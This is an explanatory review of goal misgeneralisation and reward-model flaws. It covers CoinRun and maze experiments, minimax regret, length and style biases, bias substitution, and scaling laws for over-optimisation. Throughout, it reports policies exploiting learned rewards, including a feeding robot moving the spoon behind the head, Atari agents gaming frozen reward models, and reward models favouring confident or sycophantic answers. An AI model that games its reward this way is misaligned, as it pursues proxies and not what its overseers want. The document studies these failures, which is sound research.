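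Two comparisons would have helped. The researchers could have labelled the same 158 runs with a short program that checked whether each path reached the square marked 10. Fitting a reward model to those labels would have shown whether GPT-4's judgements added anything beyond a noisy version of this check. The researchers could also have trained an agent on the game's own reward in mazes with cheese anywhere. The paper considers this option but sets it aside because the method is meant for cases where designers have no reward for the new situations or can't change the training environment. That is a reasonable aim, but this game had such a reward and its training environment could be changed, so the comparison would have shown how much performance is lost by using a reward model instead.

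### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

In the CoinRun experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the policy trained in new levels using a reward that a person had picked. It reached the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent.

The standard agent did only 3.6 percentage points better than the script that kept moving or jumping right. The researchers thought this lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, and when they watched the agent play, it ran past coins and ended up jumping against the right-hand wall. In the same level, the agent with the chosen reward turned back for the coin. In another level, where the coin was close to monsters, the standard agent stayed away from them and got stuck on the left, while the other agent jumped straight to the coin. These examples are hand-picked, but they are better evidence of a changed goal than the averages,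 because an agent can also collect more coins by surviving longer.

The paper describes its proprietary algorithm only in outline. The algorithm belongs to a family of methods that learn several explanations of the same labelled data and use unlabelled data to make their predictions differ. Here the unlabelled data were images from the agent's first 50 steps in each new level, where the coin reward and the wall reward could differ.

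A "prudent" variant of the agent helps to show how much the human choice contributed. It trained on the average of the two rewards, without asking anyone which was right, and reached the coin in 65.4% of levels. Half of the improvement over the standard agent (6.3 of 12.6 percentage points) therefore came without any human judgement, from a reward that gave the coin some weight in the new levels. The other half came from the person's choice, which provided one bit of information, the least that any ordinary method of collecting feedback could request.

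The prudent agent did well here because its two goals rarely conflict. A player can collect the coin and then carry on to the wall, or at least pass close to the coin on the way. Averaging the two candidate rewards would not produce a safe compromise if one rewarded obeying a user and the other rewarded deceiving them.

Each agent played 50,000 test levels, so the sampling error of these percentages is about 0.2 points, too small for the choice of levels to explain the differences between the agents. However, the paper reports no variation between training runs, so we don't know whether a second agent trained in the same way would match the first. It also has no agent trained on the true reward in the new levels. We therefore can't tell whether the remaining 28% of levels reflect a goal that is still partly wrong, ordinary deaths, or too little practice. The agent trained for only 100,000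 steps with the new reward, after 200 million with the old one.

### Changing the levels instead of the reward

Researchers have had better-documented success in CoinRun by keeping the game's reward and moving some of the coins. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. They counted how often agents died or got stuck separately from how often they reached the end of the level without the coin. For comparison, they worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. When 2% of the coins were randomly placed, agents reached the end without the coin less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further.

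Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end, in steps of 10% of the level's length. They averaged results over ten random seeds and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. Their finding that coins in the rightmost 20% of the level were enough is therefore more reliable than either experiment with a learned reward, and varying the coin's position is a much simpler remedy.

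A little variety in training helped less in the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, and was not enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Nait El Barj and Sautory's reward model at least helped on the same kind of task.

The same approach may work for the agent that followed its partner into a loss. According to Shah and colleagues, the team that built this agent proposed training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to copy. This also needs no reward model, because the right order of the spheres is already programmed into the game, but somebody has to realise that partners might be unreliable.

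### Minimax regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how much variety is enough and whether an automated adversary can supply it. Regret is the paper's name for the shortfall that the adversary looks for:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

If a policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Its average regret is then also at most $\varepsilon$ on whatever mix of levels $\Lambda$ it meets in deployment:

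$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon.$$

In the earlier example, 1% of training levels distinguish the goals and training ends within 0.01 of its optimum. Suppose that every deployment level distinguishes the goals, and that a policy pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.8 there. Training on average reward may then produce a policy that loses that much, whereas the minimax regret guarantee limits the loss to at most 0.01.

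The guarantee is weaker in practice. If the agent can't observe the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound has to allow for it. If the adversary doesn't find the worst levels, the bound loosens in proportion to how far it falls short. The argument also depends on a reliable reward and on designers being able to train the agent in the distinguishing levels.

The paper tests the idea in three small grid games. In each game, the researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also tried training with no such levels and with only such levels. The table gives the approximate share at which agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mix of levels began to generalise correctly.

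| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% | 8 |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% | 3 |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% | 5 |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough. In two of these games, an agent could train on thousands of levels in which its proxy failed and still keep the proxy, because those levels contributed so little to its average reward.

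The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them repeatedly, but it can use only levels that have already appeared in the training mix. The more flexible one also makes random changes to stored levels and keeps the versions that produce high regret. Both need an estimate of the best achievable reward, which is either the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level or the result from a program that solves the level exactly. Solving a level exactly is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

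In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the adversarial method generalised correctly when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. The flexible adversary with exact solutions succeeded in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When no levels did, it could succeed only if its changes could create some that did.

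All the other versions failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. The worst result was in the keys game, where the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best scores. Distinguishing levels in this game contain few chests, and the agent rarely opens many of them by chance. Its best recorded score is therefore far below what is possible, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs. The same problem seems likely in any task where success is rare, because nobody then knows how much better the agent could have done.

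All these experiments used the games' exact rewards. With a learned reward, the regret estimate would also include the reward model's errors. The adversary might then select a level because the reward model scores a strange outcome in it too highly, and training would push the policy towards that outcome.

### The reward model or the new situations?

The experiments differ in two ways that matter here: which reward the policy trained on, and whether it trained in new situations.

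| | Game's exact reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy trains only in the original situations** | The ordinary agent of Nait El Barj and Sautory: the baseline | The second agent of Nait El Barj and Sautory: better at seven region sizes |
| **Policy also trains in new situations** | Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and the minimax-regret experiments: large gains when there is enough variety | Armstrong and colleagues: coins in 71.7% of levels, against 59.1% |

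The strongest evidence is for changing the training situations while leaving the reward alone. Several teams have done this, and their agents' goals improved. The evidence for learned rewards comes from two small experiments, both of which gave the learning algorithm data from new situations. In the maze experiment, the reward model learned from runs where the cheese could be anywhere. In CoinRun, the algorithm needed images of coins away from the wall before it could find two different rewards. Neither experiment shows a reward model correcting a policy's goal when all the reward model's data came from the original situations.

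Training in new situations probably explains most of the reduction in goal misgeneralisation, and the reward model probably helps by making that training possible when nobody has programmed a reward for those situations. But the experiments haven't tested that case, because the researchers always had an exact reward available and used it to measure success.

One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train two groups of agents on varied levels of the same game, one with the exact reward and the other with a reward model fitted to feedback from those levels. The difference between the groups would measure how much performance is lost by using a learned reward. A third group would use a reward model fitted only to feedback from the original levels. If these agents also improved, feedback would have some value apart from the new situations. If the argument about CoinRun's perfect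 reward model is right, they probably wouldn't improve much.

Such an experiment should also vary when the new reward is introduced. Both tests of learned rewards tried to repair an agent that had already learned to pursue a proxy, while Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues trained with varied levels from the start. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers evidence that the order of training matters. The researchers trained 96 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze for 3 million steps, then another for 3 million more, and afterwards let them choose between pairs of objects. The agents still favoured features of their original target, even when those features played no part in the later training.

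The effect was stronger when the two targets shared a feature. For example, an agent that learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring comes to value red more, and the ring shape much less, than if it had trained on the ring alone. Reversing the order of the two targets could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

Something similar could happen if researchers tried to repair the CoinRun agent. Moving right usually brings the agent closer to the coin, even when the coin is in the middle of the level, so later training would keep rewarding the old habit along with the new goal. The agent might then learn only a weak attraction to the coin. The maze experiments used exact rewards and small networks, so they don't show how large the problem would be with a reward model. But they suggest that a learned reward that would have prevented the wrong goal from forming may not be enough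 to remove it later.

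## Why do reward models learn the wrong features?

If people compare clips only from CoinRun's original levels, their choices are equally consistent with a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the wall. Training still produces a single reward model, so something other than the data must determine how much weight each feature gets. A short calculation shows how the wrong feature can get more weight even when every human judgement is correct.

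### Two features that always coincide

Suppose a reward model scores a clip using two features, one for the coin ($c$) and one for the wall ($p$), each with a learned weight:

$$\hat r = w_c\,c + w_p\,p.$$

In training the coin is always at the wall, so a clip shows the agent reaching both or neither. The wall feature may still be larger, for instance because the wall fills more of the screen. Let $c = 1$ and $p = k$ when the agent reaches both, and let both be 0 when it reaches neither. A successful clip then scores higher than a failed one by

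$$u = w_c + k\,w_p.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences in score, so here it depends only on $u$. With $k = 3$, the weights $(2, 0)$ reward only the coin, $(0, \tfrac{2}{3})$ reward only the wall, and $(8, -2)$ reward the coin and penalise the wall. All three give $u = 2$, so they have the same loss.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss $L$:

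$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \frac{dL}{du}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_p} = k\,\frac{dL}{du}.$$

The wall's weight therefore moves $k$ times as far as the coin's at every step. If both weights start at zero, $w_p = k\,w_c$ throughout training. The coin contributes $w_c$ to the combined reward and the wall contributes $k\,w_p = k^2 w_c$, so the wall's share is $k^2/(1+k^2)$. When the wall feature is three times as large as the coin feature, the wall contributes nine tenths of the combined reward.

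If training stops at a combined reward of 2, the coin is worth 0.2 and the wall 1.8. Now compare a clip in which the agent reaches the wall without the coin with one in which it takes a coin in mid-level. The model predicts that a person will prefer the wall with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.8-0.2)}} \approx 0.83.$$

The reward model's predictions on the original levels are identical to those of a model that gives 2 for the coin and nothing for the wall. If people choose consistently, further training on those levels raises the combined reward and, with it, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice, which is 0.98 at a combined reward of 5. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also leads to the nine-to-one split, because those are the smallest weights that give the required total.

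This example is only an illustration. Real reward models are not linear and don't start from zero, and the factor of three is invented. But it gives one reason an easily learned feature can crowd out the intended one, as Langosco and colleagues found in policies.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about language models. It distinguishes how well an answer meets the request from artefacts such as its length or use of bold type. If the two are perfectly correlated, the data cannot show whether the artefact influences people's choices.

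### Accurate reward models that train bad robots

Features in real data seldom coincide perfectly, so enough comparisons might separate them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To make the conditions favourable, they had a program label the comparisons using each task's true reward, which ruled out human error, and gave the reward model all the information needed to infer that reward.

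To get varied behaviour, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. For each task they produced 324 runs this way and compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, trained a policy on the model's scores for a million steps, and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

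| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for each policy (learned / true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. The last column shows that the reward model was at fault, because it gave the higher score to the policy that failed.

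The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position along that line in centimetres, with the mouth at 0, the space in front negative and the space behind positive. The intended reward for getting close is $-|x|$, but the reward model learned something more like $x$. The two are equal in front of the face, since $-|x| = x$ whenever $x$ is negative. But 10 cm past the mouth, the intended reward is $-10$ and the learned one is $+10$. The policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

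In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model could correctly rank a folded arm below one that reached the target. But fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. During reinforcement learning, the policy reached speeds so far beyond those in the data that, even with its small weight, speed outweighed everything else.

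The researchers call speed a distractor, a feature that the reward model can observe but that plays no part in the true reward. Performance on the reaching task improved drastically when they removed distractors, and the more distractors they left in, the worse it got. Removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot, because its reward model had learned the wrong function of a feature it needs, the spoon's position.

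Mistakes in the labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose at random more often when two runs were close, who gave less weight to early events, who skipped pairs of bad runs, or who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The random choices mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In the feeding task, the reward learned from these labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165, where 0 means equivalent). But it was farther from the true reward in the states that the policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

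Hiding information from the reward model did even more damage. When the reward model for feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so results depend a good deal on details of the set-up.

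The obvious repairs mostly failed:

- Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at reaching only from 4% to 10% and at scratching from 0% to 1%.
- Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies.
- A penalty for visiting states unlike the training data made performance worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the detector behind the penalty.
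- In a preliminary test, the researchers added comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour over 50 rounds. Test error stayed low and the behaviour stayed poor.

In the scratching task, giving the reward model an explicit signal for whether a proper scratch had just occurred helped. To infer this from positions and forces, the network would have had to combine several features, each relevant only in certain circumstances, and it relied on simpler patterns instead. But misidentification isn't inevitable. In a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, it disappeared once the reward model had 7,140 comparisons.

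The study used small networks and few seeds, and all the training runs came from one expert with varying amounts of random action, which left large gaps in what the reward model had seen. It is still strong evidence against judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which have the same gaps as the training data. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

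### Length, format and style

The features that language reward models can learn in place of quality are often easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and the overlap in wording between question and answer. People's preferences correlate with some of these. In the 700,000 comparisons that Liu and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. Part of this is probably legitimate, since a fuller answer is often better, but a model could still beat chance by counting words.

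In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how far reward models rely on such features. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible, for example by padding a short answer or turning a paragraph into a numbered list. They then ran the pairs through four reward models and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%.

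The preference for lists was the strongest but did the least harm by this measure, with only about 15% disagreement, because people liked the lists too. A strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself show that a reward model has gone wrong. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the people, since three raters will not always settle a close case reliably.

The same researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A slight imbalance in the data had become a much stronger tendency in the model. On the rewritten pairs, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but a clear positive one with the reward model's (+0.36).

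Newer reward models can still learn the wrong features. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader of a public ranking, on school mathematics. Each question came with a wrong answer of about 184 words and two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The oldest model chose the short correct answer little more often than chance, but it often chose the long one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

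All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", they picked it over a wrong answer less often, and accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Their scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. People are unlikely to anticipate this resemblance as a proxy goal, and it is harder to measure than the number of exclamation marks. All five models also showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

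A rater's choice between two answers doesn't reveal the reasons for it. To address this, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives the reward model extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt. On a standard set of preferences, this raised a ranking quality score from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the score measures agreement with more preferences of the same kind, which Tien and colleagues found to be a poor guide to behaviour. An explicit length input may also make it easier for the model to use length as a proxy.

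### Training on pairs that separate the features

Comparing a coin in the middle of the level with a wall without a coin also removes the ambiguity in the two-feature calculation. If the coin is worth 2 to the rater and the wall nothing, the original pairs require $w_c + 3w_p = 2$ and the new ones require $w_c - 3w_p = 2$. Only the weights $(2, 0)$ satisfy both. A tie would also remove the ambiguity. If the rater is indifferent between reaching the wall and reaching nothing, then $3w_p = 0$, and the original pairs give $w_c = 2$.

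Such pairs already occur in language data. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real votes by keeping pairs in which people preferred one answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Researchers can also create such pairs for training.

Liu and colleagues do this by shuffling existing data. They pair a prompt's own answer with an answer written for another prompt, and label the on-topic answer as better. They also pair two off-topic answers and label them a tie. Since the off-topic answers come from the same dataset, long or heavily formatted answers are now as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, and the model has to use the prompt to tell them apart. The method needs no list of artefacts and no new human judgements. They kept only the new examples on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong, which left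 2.4 million comparisons in total.

Average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better one is known, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers (1,723 characters on average, down from 2,416), and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%. These results are better evidence than the benchmark score because they show how a trained policy behaves. In another test, the researchers introduced an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers. The new reward model picked answers with that phrase much less often. However, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

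Shuffling can remove only artefacts that don't depend on the prompt. An answer that flatters the user's stated opinion is on topic, so it would probably still count as the better one in most of the new pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, go further with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in just one of them. The reward model trains on the original and rewritten answers as a pair, labelled with which is better. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties.

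In the terms of *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), the shuffling method weakens the influence of irrelevant features and Crome strengthens the influence of relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues compared the percentage accuracy of both methods on RewardBench with that of ordinary training, using the same base model and data.

| Training method | Average | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
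|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Shuffled answers | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Here the shuffling method improved reasoning slightly but made safety worse, the reverse of the original results with other training data. The gain on hard chat questions appeared with both sets of training data, so it is more dependable. Crome did best overall, but with other base models or another type of reward model it sometimes scored lower than the shuffling method on chat.

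Crome also did better than ordinary training and shuffling on 21 of 23 changes that paraphrased the inputs or added irrelevant text. Its accuracy was still about 20% lower on the altered inputs than on the originals. Since these changes don't affect the meaning, a reward model that had learned only the right features would have been equally accurate on both.

Crome depends on a language model to identify which qualities matter and to change one without disturbing the others. If that model treats confidence as accuracy, the reward model will learn the same mistake from thousands of examples. The results don't seem to require an especially strong language model, since Crome still averaged 85.2% with a smaller open one, against 82.5% for shuffling.

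Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models directly on pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled version was labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench held steady. The gain is modest for a method that targeted the same features the test measured. The method also requires knowing those features beforehand, and always labelling one style as worse risks the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length.

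### When one bias replaces another

A reward model can usually learn from more than two features. Add a third to the CoinRun illustration, say scenery that appears only near the end of a level, and make it twice as large as the coin feature. Credit is proportional to the square of a feature's size, so the coin, wall and scenery get 1/14, 9/14 and 4/14 of the credit. If the designers notice the wall feature, remove it from the model's inputs and retrain, the coin's share rises from 7% to 20% and the scenery gets the other 80%. The model still mostly rewards the wrong feature, which is now the scenery.

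Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed something similar in a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained it against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word fragment in the answer. The penalty cut the average answer from 204 fragments to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes extra words, so penalising length discourages it, and reward models already favour answers that sound sure. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

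Editing the reward model itself can be more precise. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, found the direction in which they differed on average, and removed that component before the model computed a score. In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The technique also reduced the penalties for uncertainty and the effects of an answer's position in a list. It failed for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users who were wrong also removed some agreement with users who were right.

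Benchmark scores alone cannot guarantee that any of these repairs will work. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. Every score computed on the test data is identical in all four cases, even a score that uses the true reward. Yet after training, one policy has improved without picking up a new bias, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has picked up a new bias without improving, and the fourth has got worse because the correction went too far.

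A survey of 30 published methods for correcting biases found that none was reported in enough detail to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another. It recommends training or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This would still miss any bias that nobody had thought to measure.

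## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reward model?

A reward model can serve one agent well and then fail when a second agent trains on it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this result from an experiment with nine Atari games. In each game, an agent learned from demonstrations and from a reward model, which trained alongside it on comparisons of short clips. A program made the comparisons using the game's score, which ruled out human error in the labels. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards.

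Although starting with a fully trained reward model should have made the new agent's task easier, the agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's scores rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that earned reward from the model but not from the game. The original agents sometimes did this too, but new comparisons of their latest behaviour corrected the reward model. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped.

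In CoinRun, researchers caused the distribution shift by moving the coin, whereas in the Atari experiment the policy caused it. Training searches for outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overrating is most likely for outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, so training tends to push the policy towards such outputs. The result is over-optimisation, in which further optimisation raises the reward model's score while true performance falls.

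### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_0$ from which training started. For a given prompt, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$ and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time. If training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If the policy always gives the first answer, the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It is 0 when nothing has changed, and it is large when the policy often gives answers that used to be rare.

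Developers of language models commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

This KL penalty, whose strength is $\eta$, should keep the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model trained.

### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would require a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results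 with the gold model.

They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, the usual name for picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers at run time. The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

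The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The table works through the best-of-n curve with the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

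| $d$ | KL divergence | Answers per prompt ($n$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

True reward peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$ and falls back to zero at $d = a/b = 4$. At that point, the answer the system picks from 24 million is on average no better than a single answer from the starting policy.

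Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. One is random noise in the reward model. The highest-scoring answer probably owes part of its score to noise, so true quality improves less than the score does. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in true quality. This kind of error lowers $a$ and slows improvement, but it can't make true quality fall. The researchers attribute the fall, and hence $b$, mostly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, but beyond some length, making an answer longer no longer improves it.

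Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward of policies optimised against them peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

At any given divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had about the same gold score as those trained without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their experiment also measures only the gap between a small reward model and the gold model, not the further gap between the gold model and what people want.

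### What later work confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. Some methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the curve did, so the rise and fall in performance is better established than the exact formula.

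Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a reward model trains on $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

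The divergence limits the gain, as in the earlier curves, until $K$ reaches roughly $\log M$. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows slowly with the amount of data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles $\log M$ from 6.9 to 13.8. By the formula, this doubles the safe divergence but raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

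The researchers tested the part of the rule that concerns data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line in $M$ fitted much worse (0.571). But $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), and the square root was clearly better only for the larger reward models, which were trained on labels without noise. The researchers used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting sampled answers, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy or with human labels.

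The theory behind the rule also leaves out errors of generalisation. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer. Real reward models do generalise between answers, and the failures over length and confidence came from generalising wrongly.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) revises the square-root relationship. For a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength $\eta$, it shows that the gain in expected reward equals $\eta$ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. It also proves that the gap between policies optimised for the true and learned rewards depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on $1/\eta$, so the same error matters more when the penalty is weaker. The analysis assumes that learned rewards are right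 on average, so it doesn't cover reward models that systematically favour, say, long answers.

KL divergence is also an unreliable warning sign. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained language models of three sizes with an extra reward for keeping their outputs varied. The 2.8-billion-parameter model became severely over-optimised at divergences similar to those at which the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse. At the higher of two learning rates, all three quickly became over-optimised, however large the extra reward was. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

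### Why a small average error can cause a large loss

Suppose answers range in true quality from 0 to 10, and the best ordinary ones are worth 8. A reward model scores every answer correctly except one kind of flawed answer, which is worth 0 but scores 10. The starting policy writes this kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, so the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's answers is only $10^2/10{,}000 = 0.01$.

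A best-of-n system picks a flawed answer whenever one is among the candidates. This happens 0.1% of the time with 10 candidates, 9.5% with 1,000, and 99.3% with 50,000. As n grows, the average quality of the chosen answers falls towards zero, although the reward model's average error on ordinary answers stays just as small.

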